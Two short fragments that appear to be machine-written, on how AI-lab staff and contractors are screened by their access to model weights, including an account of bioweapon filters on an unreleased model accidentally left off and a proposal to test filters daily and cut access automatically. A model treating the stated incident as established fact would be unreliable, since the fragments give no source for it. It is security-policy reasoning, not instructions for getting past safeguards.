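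The safety tester can get dangerous help from the model, but she can't take a copy of it as long as she works through an interface that limits her output. If the company gave her the weight files to speed up her tests, her job would immediately become critical. The guard knows nothing about AI but could let a thief into the building. Both get a background check, declare outside interests and are rescreened every 18 months.

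A contractor's screening category depends on whether the model's bioweapon filters are on. When Anthropic accidentally left these filters off, contractors with access to an unreleased model would have moved into the controlled category without anyone noticing. Screening all contractors would be slow and expensive, so the company should test the filters daily and cut off access automatically when they fail.
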